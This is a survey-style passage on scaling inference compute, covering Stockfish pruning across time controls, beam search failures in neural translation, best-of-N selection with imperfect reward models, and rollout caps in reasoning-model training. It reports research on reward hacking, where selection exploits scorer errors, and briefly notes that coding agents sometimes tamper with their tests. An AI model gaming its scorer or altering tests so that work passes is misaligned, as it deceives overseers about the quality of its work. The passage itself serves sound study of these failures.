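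Another tuning, in November 2025, followed a change of neural network. It made futility pruning and extensions more aggressive (Monroe, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656*). It narrowly failed in short games, with 27,616 wins and 27,719 losses in 108,320 games. It then passed three longer tests, with estimated gains of 2.6 Elo in long games, 4.0 in very long games and 7.2 in very long games with several threads.

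The gain does not always grow as games get longer. The settings in Next Chess Move's *VLTC tuning* lost about 2.5 Elo in short games and gained 2.2 in long ones, but only 1.3 in very long ones. The most recent example, from May 2026, is a tuning reported in *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (FauziAkram, 2026). It passed two tests at the very, very long setting, and the developers accepted it although it had probably made the engine slightly weaker in short games (an estimated −1.5 ± 1.5 Elo).

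All these settings suited long searches better than short ones, but a change from August 2025 did the opposite. *Dev Builds » 20250816-0951* (Geschwentner, 2025) describes new formulas that made the size of a reduction depend on the logarithm of the search depth. They passed in both short and long games, which met the project's normal standard. Geschwentner removed them eight days later because Stockfish had lost strength in a check at the very, very long setting (*Dev Builds » 20250824-1730*, 2025). The version without them gained about 2 Elo there, but Geschwentner adjusted some other values at the same time, so removing the formulas may not account for all of the gain.

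Geschwentner had tuned the formulas in short games, which contain few very deep searches, so the values they gave at great depth may have been little more than extrapolation. A test with six times the tuning budget was not enough to expose the problem.

The table gives the estimates in Elo, calculated from the wins, draws and losses. A dash means that the developers reported no test.

| Change | Short | Long | Very long | Very long, several threads |
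|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 tuning | −14.3 | +3.4 | +15.7 | – |
| *VLTC tuning* | −2.5 | +2.2 | +1.3 | – |
| August 2025 reduction formulas | +3.3 | +1.9 | – | about −2 |
| November 2025 tuning | −0.3 | +2.6 | +4.0 | +7.2 |
| May 2026 tuning | −1.5 | – | – | +1.4 and +2.4 |

### More time does not always call for less pruning

One of Stockfish's pruning rules fits the expectation that an engine should prune less when it has more time. The rule skips moves that have worked poorly as follow-ups to the moves before them. In *Dev Builds » 20220209-1617* (2022), Chaly writes that stricter versions of this rule are "really good at providing green STCs and then failing at LTC miserably", meaning that they pass tests in short games but fail in long ones. A tuning run of a million fairly short games had just made the rule stricter again, and Chaly undid that change by hand before submitting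 the rest.

For other rules, results in short games are a poor guide to results in long ones. The developers mark these settings as scalers in the source code and warn that they "have proven non-linear scaling". They optimised them for games of 180+1.8 or longer and ask anyone who changes them to test at similar lengths. According to their comments, more frequent futility pruning and easier conditions for extensions generally work well with more time. For one group of important positions, they say, small or even negative reductions are better in short games, while larger reductions are better in long ones. An engine with more time should therefore prune more in some places and less in others, and developers have had to run test games to find out which.

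One of the rules changes with the budget. Once Stockfish has completed a search of more than 29 levels, it lowers the minimum remaining depth for considering singular extensions by one level.

Changes to the shape of the search tree seem especially sensitive to time. In *LMR testing*, a chess programmer who posts as gaard (2023) observed that such changes can gain Elo in short games and lose it in long ones, or the reverse. This is only one developer's experience, but it is plausible because a small difference in how many moves the engine follows at each level multiplies with depth. Counts in Stockfish's *Useful data* show that version 10 needs about 7 times as many positions as version 17 to reach a depth of 20, 21 times as many for a depth of 30 and 338 times as many for a depth of 49. These depths are not quite comparable, since the two versions reduce and extend moves differently. Mistakes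 in choosing which moves to skip can also accumulate with depth.

Changes elsewhere in the search can also make a setting outdated. VandeVondele found that the value of early futility pruning had risen from about 30 to 50 Elo in a year and a half, largely because of such changes. In the same note, VandeVondele reported that the value of this pruning depended strongly on the length of the game, while the value of singular extensions did not. The result for extensions is compatible with the 2022 tuning, because they could be equally useful at every length even if the best number of them changes.

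### Stockfish still improves with time

All these tests compare two versions of Stockfish with the same amount of time. The results are very different when the same version plays itself and one side gets more time. *Useful data* reports a 1,000-game match in which the engine with eight times as long to think (480+4.8 against 60+0.6) won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 Elo. Even 20% more time added about 29 Elo for version 17.1. In matches at fixed depths, each extra level of depth made the engine stronger, and the 18th, the deepest tested, still added 52 Elo.

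The largest misfit in the table is about 16 Elo, so giving the old version eight times as long would have improved its play far more than its outdated settings weakened it. But these figures are averages, so they do not rule out game-tree pathology in some positions.

An outdated engine can still waste a larger share of its compute budget in longer games. Version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well in short games, and about 16 times as long in long games. When both get equal time, version 17's lead hardly changes between short and long games (165 and 164 Elo with one set of openings). The time ratio grows because each doubling of time adds less strength in longer games, so the older engine needs more doublings to catch up. Pruning is only part of the difference between the versions, since they also use different neural networks.

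### Beam search in translation

The neural translation systems of the late 2010s also had to prune, because they had far too many possible outputs to examine. Such a system writes one token at a time. Given a source sentence *x* and the tokens already written, its model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole translation *y* is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

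log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σⱼ log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁, *x*).

The system looks for the translation with the highest total. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

Beam search makes the problem manageable by keeping only a few partial translations. The number it keeps is called the beam width. At each step, the program extends every partial translation with every possible token, scores the results and keeps the best. With a beam width of 5, it scores about 160,000 extensions per step and keeps five. It stops when the best candidate is a finished translation. With a beam width of 1, called greedy search, the program picks the most likely token at every step. Beam search never returns to a partial translation it has discarded,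 whereas Stockfish starts again at each new depth.

When Koehn and Knowles (2017) widened the beam for eight language pairs in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, translation quality rose at first and then, in almost all cases, fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. The drop was unexpected. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, explains that beam search looked simplistic beside the much more elaborate searches of older statistical systems, so one would have blamed bad translations on the search before blaming the model.

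The wider searches worked as intended, finding translations to which the model gave higher probabilities, but those translations were also shorter. Every added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long translation can score lower than a short one even if each of its words is a good choice. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each token of a good ten-token translation and to the marker that ends it. The translation's probability is then 0.5^11, or about 1 in 2,000. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to ending the sentence before writing anything, the empty translation is about twice as probable.

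A narrow beam never finds the empty translation. At the first step, the end marker is ranked against all the words that could plausibly begin the translation, and a beam of 5 drops it. A beam of several hundred might keep it. The empty translation's score then stays at 1 in 1,000, while the other candidates' scores fall below that as they grow longer.

### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne wanted to find the translation that the model scored highest. They began with the score of the best translation found by beam search. Their program then explored the possible translations one branch at a time, abandoning a branch when its score fell below that of the best complete translation so far. This pruning never discards the highest-scoring translation, because adding tokens can only lower the score. The search was too slow for practical use, but it let them check all 2,169 sentences of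 a standard English–German test.

They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the model's top choice | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

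The model's highest-scoring translation was empty for more than half the sentences, and for almost all source sentences of over 40 tokens. A stronger model reduced the share of empty translations to 25.8%. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 took ten times as long and still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences, so ordinary systems avoided the worst of the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

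The beam was introduced to save computation, but it also limited the effect of the model's bias toward short sentences. A more thorough search returned more of the short translations that the model scored highly. Banning empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many were only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length.

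Researchers have proposed several causes. Stahlberg and Byrne cite Murray and Chiang, who argued that a model choosing one token at a time has trouble allowing for how much probability the rest of a long sentence will use up. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes an earlier finding that the training data was partly responsible, because some of its "translations" were exact copies of the source sentence. It also notes that Cohen and Beck found similar declines in image captioning and summarisation.

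### Length normalisation as a repair

Length normalisation, a popular fix, divides a translation's total log-probability by its length. In the example above, the good translation averages log 0.5, or −0.69, per token, while the empty one averages log 0.001, or −6.9, so the good one now scores much higher.

Koehn and Knowles found that this raised the best achievable quality for five of their eight language pairs. It also moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases. The repair extended the range of budgets over which more search helped, but quality still fell with wider beams.

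Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation with exact search on the roughly half of their sentences for which exact search was feasible. It raised the score from 27.2 BLEU to 36.4, a large improvement but still below the 37.0 from an ordinary beam of 10 without normalisation. They object that length normalisation has no justification in probability theory and that such methods often work for only one beam width unless retuned. Their own results, however, show little sensitivity to beam width, since the normalised scores stayed between 36.3 and 36.4 at widths of 10 and 30 and in exact search.

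They also gave exact search the length of the human translation. It then scored 37.9, which was 0.9 more than the beam of 10. A real system would not have this information, but the result suggests that the extra search did little harm once the length was right.

### Beam search in modern language models

Much of today's text generation avoids the problem because it doesn't search for the most probable output. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), systems now more often write open-ended text by sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. When they use beam search, widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still recommends beam search for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation and summarisation, but considers it less suitable for dialogue and stories.

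Earlier results still influence which beam widths translation researchers test. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) studied two large multilingual models, NLLB-200 and the newer Tower+, a language model adapted for translation. They tested only widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 because earlier work had found very wide beams ineffective. Even within that range, the best width for NLLB-200 varied a lot across 124 target languages, so a single default such as 5 suits some languages better than others. The experiments don't show whether very wide beams still reduce translation quality.

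*Salute the Classic* (2024) reports a milder pattern in a language model trained further on 100,000 German–English sentence pairs. Wider beams made its output look more like the human translations but hardly changed a score for comparing meaning. The extra search was mostly wasted but did no obvious harm.

The decline does reappear when language models use beam search for reasoning, where the program keeps several partial solutions to a problem. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions. When they ranked partial solutions by the probability the model assigned to their text, no width they tried did better than a width of 1. Much wider beams helped when the rankings came from a separate network trained to score reasoning steps.

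They attribute the difference to noise in the scores. The widest useful beam grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the true advantage of correct solutions over incorrect ones and σ is the size of the scorer's random errors. Doubling Δ/σ multiplies the exponent by four, so, ignoring constants, a maximum useful width of 3 would become 3^4, or 81. The translation models had a different fault, a consistent preference for short outputs. Random errors can mislead a wide search even if the scorer has no such preference.

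### Why chess and translation differ

Stockfish usually stops searching long before a chess game would end and relies on a neural network's estimate of the position, which can be wrong. A deeper search follows the opponent's replies further before using the network, and it sometimes reaches a checkmate or a forced draw, where the rules of chess settle the result. More search therefore gives the engine more chances to correct a bad estimate. A pruning rule can delay these corrections, so the choice of rule affects how much strength the engine gains from extra time.

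A translation search has no equivalent of checkmate. However far it goes, it scores sentences only by the probability the model assigns them, and nothing in the search tests whether they are good translations. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search found the most probable sentence, but that sentence was usually not worth reading. The problem was also harder to notice in translation than in chess. Stockfish's developers could detect a pruning rule that fit poorly from the wins and losses they were already counting, whereas a translation system's own score rose as its output got worse, and only a comparison with human translations revealed the decline.

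## What happens when an imperfect scorer picks from more candidates?

An imperfect scorer usually picks better answers with more candidates to choose from, at least up to a point. Beyond that point, quality may keep rising, level off or fall, depending on the scorer's errors among the few candidates it rates highest. The effect is hard to calculate for beam search in translation, which discards sentences before finishing them. Best-of-N is much easier to analyse because it scores only finished answers.

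### How best-of-N works

Best-of-N draws N answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The answers usually differ because the model samples its tokens. Doubling N doubles the compute used for both writing and scoring, so N measures the compute budget.

As the number of candidates grows, the winner becomes more unusual. With 10 candidates, it has about a 10% chance of coming from the top 1% of the model's answers by score. That chance rises to 63% with 100 candidates and almost 100% with 1,000. A test of the scorer on a few hundred typical answers includes only a handful from that top 1%.

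### Errors that waste part of the search

Suppose the true quality of each answer follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winning score among 10 answers averages √2 × 1.54, or about 2.2. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score.

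| Candidates | Winning score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

More candidates always help here, so an operator would be right to use as many as possible, regardless of the scores. The scorer overstates the winner's quality by 1.1 with 10 candidates and by 2.3 with 1,000. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

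The same reasoning works when quality and error have different variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if both are normal and independent with mean 0, an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of

*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the errors had three times the variance of quality, a quarter of the winning score would reflect actual quality. This fraction is never negative, so this kind of error cannot make quality fall as the score rises. Quality can fall only if the error distribution has a different shape or the errors depend on the answer's quality.

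### When wrong answers have more variable scores

A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so best-of-N succeeds if at least one correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses when this happens. In its main example, the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw.

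The highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log *n*). With few candidates the means matter most. The square root keeps growing, however, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the higher maximum. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of candidates at which the wrong answers catch up:

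*n*\* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and σc = 1, *n*\* is about 7 if σw is 1.5 and about 3,000 if σw is 1.25. If σw is 1.1, *n*\* is about 5 × 10²¹, which no operator will ever reach.

Yano and colleagues describe *n*\* as a leading-order scale, not the exact optimum. A numerical calculation for a model that answers correctly half the time shows that the distinction matters.

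| Candidates | Accuracy if σw = 1.5 | Accuracy if σw = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 74% |
| 100 | 45% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 68% |

In the first case, accuracy peaks at 5 candidates, close to *n*\*. In the second, it peaks at about 30, roughly a hundredth of *n*\*, but then declines so slowly that it is still about 63% at 3,000 candidates.

Yano and colleagues also examined real scores, using several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics. In 70.8% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the harmful combination. Yet with one reward model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, overall accuracy rose at every step, from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192. In the cases the researchers classed as reward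 hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

The formula for *n*\* suggests why the harmful combination can be so common even when overall accuracy still rises. Using that reward model's average scores, *n*\* is a few hundred for Llama-3-8B on grade-school problems but a number with dozens of digits for Pythia-12B on competition problems. These figures are rough because they use averages over many problems, and each problem has its own *n*\*. Still, they show that the combination is a weak warning without an estimate of how many candidates it takes to do harm.

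### Quality at the top of the ranking

Scores need not be normal, and true quality need not be simply right or wrong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a more general description. They rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by score and let *u* be an answer's position, so that an answer at *u* = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others. *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of the answers at that position. The expected quality of the best-of-N winner is then

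*V*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) · *N u*^(*N*−1) d*u*.

The factor *N u*^(*N*−1) is the probability density of the winner's position, and it concentrates near *u* = 1 as N grows. In the example with σw = 1.5, *Q* peaks at around the 84th percentile, where 69% of answers are correct. At about the 99.98th percentile, only 12% are correct. Going from a small budget to a large one therefore moves the typical winner from scores where most answers are correct to scores where most are wrong.

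Gui and colleagues prove that quality can fall as N grows only if *Q* falls somewhere, and that the best-of-N curve never has more turning points than *Q*. They also prove that changing *Q* only in the top fraction δ of the ranking changes the result by at most *N*δ times the range of possible qualities. A fault confined to the top 0.1% therefore changes the result for 10 candidates by at most 1% of that range, but it can dominate the result for 1,000. No experiment with a limited pool of answers can rule out such a fault further up the ranking.

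With very many candidates, the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of a model's answers have a quality of 1 and the other half 0, and the scorer gives one answer a 10. Either a good answer got an error of 9 or a bad answer got an error of 10. The table compares three error distributions: a standard normal, a Laplace whose probability density shrinks by a factor of *e* with each extra unit of error, and a power law whose density shrinks with the fourth power of the error.

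| Type of error | Chance that a score of 10 belongs to a good answer | Chance for a score of 100 | As N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | quality keeps rising |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | quality levels off |
| Power law | 60% | 51% | quality returns to the average |

If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. If the errors follow a power law, errors of 9 and 10 are nearly equally common, and the ranking at extreme scores is close to random. Using extra compute to score more candidates is then no better than returning the first answer.

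The selected answer can also be worse than one chosen at random. Gui and colleagues show that this happens even with normally distributed errors if the largest errors fall on answers of below-average quality, much as in Yano and colleagues' example. In one simulation of this failure, the scorer still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

They then looked for downturns in public data covering 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average answer, and all 6 involved writing Python programs. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at 2 candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by between 8 and 17 points at 32 candidates. The other 59 combinations did not have this problem in the top eighth, but the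 data don't cover pools of hundreds of answers.

### The first careful measurement

Before 2022, researchers had often seen reward models fail under heavy selection, but human ratings were too expensive for them to measure this in detail. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and used the smaller models as scorers. The gold model was cheap enough to score every selected answer, so they could measure "true" quality as the scorers picked from up to 60,000 candidates.

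The gold score rose at first and later fell. They described its change from the starting point with a simple formula,

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

Here *d* measures how far selection shifts the answers from the model's ordinary output, and α and β depend on the scorer. The formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

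According to the formula, quality declines slowly after its peak because *d* grows very slowly with N. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak is at 100 candidates, selecting from 1,000 still keeps about 92% of the peak gain, and selecting from 60,000 keeps about 56%. The whole gain would be lost at about 5 million candidates.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality held up better under selection. More training data also helped, but less predictably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. Using a larger model to write the answers left the peak at almost the same *d*.

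Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may learn to reward length without limit. They acknowledge that the gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment misses any fault that the gold model shares with the scorers trained on its labels. The experiment also used language models from the GPT-3 family, so its values of α and β are weak evidence about current systems, though later studies have found the same rise and fall.

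### Code that passes its tests

A test suite either passes or fails an answer, so an agent can draw answers until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this method on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems whose tests miss some mistakes. Drawing more answers doesn't make the tests stricter, so false positives (wrong programs that pass) limit accuracy at any compute budget.

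Suppose that 20% of a model's programs for some problem are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. Then a fifth of the passing programs are wrong, so the first program to pass has an 80% chance of being correct, whether it took 2 attempts or 2,000.

Across many problems, extra attempts can do net harm. Suppose a model attempts 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. On the easy problems, half of its programs are correct and the rest fail the tests. On the hard problems, none of its programs are correct, but 3% pass the tests anyway. After 5 attempts per problem, it has about 58 correct programs and 6 wrong ones that passed. After 100 attempts per problem, it has 60 correct and 38 wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts per problem is 5.

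Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they counted the harm from false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the tests. They also found that weaker models had higher false positive rates, so a weak enough model could not match a single attempt by a strong one, however many times it was resampled. The models in this study only wrote programs and could not tamper with the tests, whereas coding agents sometimes tamper with theirs.

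### Robots with a flawed simulator

A robot can use best-of-N by proposing several short movements, simulating each and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 60 task cases, such as handing over a can or placing an apple on a plate without touching a simulated person's hand. Each time, the robot chose among 1 to 75 candidate movements, and the researchers ran each case ten times per setting.

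The robot's world was simulated, so the researchers could give the scorer either an exact copy of it or a flawed one. In the flawed copies, the predicted object positions had random errors of about 10 centimetres, or the arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The scorer rated each movement on its predicted progress on the task, with a penalty for predicted safety violations. A task counted as safely completed if the robot reached its goal without a violation.

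| Cases and scorer | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, exact copy | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, flawed copies | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human-safety group, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle group, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
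| Handing over a soda can, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

On average, more candidates still helped when the scorer was flawed. With the flawed scorer, safe completion rose about half as much as with the exact copy, but violations fell only about a fifth as much. An operator who looked only at completed tasks would miss most of that shortfall.

The reversals are large, but there is less evidence for them. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups and tasks after seeing the results, and each group's percentage comes from 50 episodes and each task's from only 10. When they ran each case 18 times, safe completion in the human-safety group still fell, from 77% to 64%.

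That decline is also not a clear case of reward hacking, because the predicted score of the chosen movements fell too. The obstacle group with position errors is a clearer example of reward hacking. When the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, the average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, but the score from the exact copy fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

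A filter that rejects every movement with a predicted violation would not solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to saved decisions with position errors, the number of selected movements that still caused a violation rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may be because they left out 268 decisions with 5 candidates, where no candidate looked safe. But a filter can only act on violations that the simulator predicts, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a dangerous movement that looks both safe and effective.

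### Soft selection

If the highest score is often the most overstated, a program can choose at random in a way that favors high scorers. Soft best-of-N gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 1, a candidate that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

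In the robot study with 75 candidates, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm was too weak. When the arm was too responsive, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. With position errors, safe completion rose only slightly, from 44.5% to 45.8%. The soft selection results use the best of the four settings tried for each type of error, and no single setting was best for every type.

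Two of the softened results are better than the 49.8% from ordinary best-of-N with the exact copy, probably because even the exact copy is only a proxy that scores five control steps and not the whole task. Khattar and colleagues also refitted the balance between safety and progress in the score. This largely repaired the results for the human-safety group but lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% across the held-out cases in which the arm was too weak.

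### HedgeTune

Soft selection works only if λ suits the scorer. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true score to choose λ or the number of candidates. It calculates how expected true quality changes with the setting and looks for the point where a further increase stops helping. The true scores can come from a scorer that takes more compute, since the program uses them only once, for calibration.

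Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the scores so that only the top 5% were misleading. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done. Where quality rose and then fell as candidates were added, the tuned methods stayed at or near the peak. Some small models' scores matched the larger model's so poorly that the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scorer.

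HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as the setting increases, but Gui and colleagues' result allows as many turning points as *Q* has. If a scorer has separate faults in its top 10% and its top 0.1%, true quality could therefore decline a second time beyond the range of the calibration data.

### Pessimism about high scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a bound on how far the winner's expected quality can fall short of that of a better way of answering. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the bound is roughly

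*C*/*N* + ε√*N*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The scorer's typical error on ordinary answers is ε, and *C* is larger if good answers are rarer in the model's output. The first term shrinks because more candidates make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was before, including an answer that the scorer badly overrates.

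With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at about 160 candidates. With a tenth of the scorer error, it is smallest at about 740, so even a large improvement in the scorer supports only a moderately larger budget. This is a worst-case calculation, and a real scorer may do much better.

Their alternative limits how much selection can favour any one answer. The program sets a threshold and weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds that threshold. Answers that don't exceed it get zero weight. A setting, β, controls how cautious the selection is. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than about 11 times as likely as in ordinary sampling, however many candidates the program draws.

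Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-N with 10,000 candidates returns such an answer 63% of the time, while the pessimistic method returns one at most about 0.1% of the time. The same limit applies to excellent answers that are equally rare, so the pessimistic method loses some of the benefit of a large search.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, performance stays at or above a minimum level for every sufficiently large N. Accuracy can still fall with more candidates if it starts above that minimum. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse, while the pessimistic method did not decline. An operator still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the scorer's error, which is usually unknown.

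### A limit on the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of candidates before adding more makes the selection worse. For each combination of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to check whether the top eighth of the ranking was worse than average. If it was, they chose a limit below 32 candidates and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations where this happened, the limit improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over always using 32. A form of soft selection did equally well. Over all 65 combinations, the gains were under 1 point because most needed no limit.

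The check requires answers already labeled right or wrong. The scorer's ordinary ranking accuracy, which needs the same labels, was almost as good at predicting which combinations would benefit. The spread of the highest scores needs no labels but was a poor predictor.

Yano and colleagues propose a way to limit the number of candidates without using labels. As their method draws answers, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes the higher one represents correct answers, and stops once the number of answers passes the estimated *n*\*. With the Skywork reward model and up to 8,192 candidates, this saved 28% of the computation and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, half of the 15.8% that the same scorer achieved with 32 candidates. The rule may stop too late because it is based on *n*\*, which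 can be far beyond the best number of candidates.

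## Do reasoning models trained on short answers lose the benefit of long ones?

Small reasoning models trained on short answers can lose most of the benefit of long ones, at least on hard mathematics problems. With a higher token limit, they generally don't get worse, but they leave the extra tokens unused, while the same models without that training keep improving. On science and coding questions, the loss is often small and the answers use far fewer tokens. It is harder to tell whether long reasoning can itself make answers worse, because models also write more when a problem is difficult.

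### What a rollout cap teaches

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a thinking trace, before it answers. In the trace it may try an approach, check the result and start again. The model ends the trace by generating a special marker and then writes its answer. The inference compute it uses therefore depends on how long its traces tend to be, as well as on the operator's limit.

Some of those habits come from RLVR. In GRPO, a popular version, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The training program then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

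advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the average and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Developers usually cap rollout length because long rollouts take a lot of compute, which can grow with the square of their length. A rollout that reaches the cap has no answer to check, so it normally gets a reward of 0.

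Suppose a model makes eight attempts with a cap of 8,000 tokens. Two finish with the right answer, one with a wrong answer, and five reach the cap before finishing. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. One of the unfinished attempts might have reached the right answer 2,000 tokens later, but training discourages it as much as the wrong answer.

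### Budget internalization

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested how training with a rollout cap affects a model's use of larger budgets. The researchers, most of them at the software company JetBrains, further trained three small open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They trained each model with two different caps and three random seeds per cap, for 18 runs in total. They then tested the models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with limits both below and far above the caps.

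The chosen caps were shorter than the models usually need. Before the extra training, Qwen3.5-4B hit an 8,000-token limit on 95% of its AIME attempts, but a 64,000-token limit on only 7%.

The table compares each trained model with its base model, the same reasoning model before the extra training. Leads are in percentage points. Average lengths are for the largest limit, which was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others.

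| Model | Rollout cap | Lead at the cap | Lead at the largest limit | Average length, base → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,900 → 1,100 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,900 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,100 → 1,000 |
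| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,100 → 2,000 |

All 18 runs showed the same reversal, which Zavidnyi and colleagues call budget internalization. A model has internalized its training budget if its answers stop getting longer and more accurate above that budget, while its base model still uses more tokens and improves.

One of the Qwen runs with an 8,000-token cap shows where the two models cross.

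| Tokens allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
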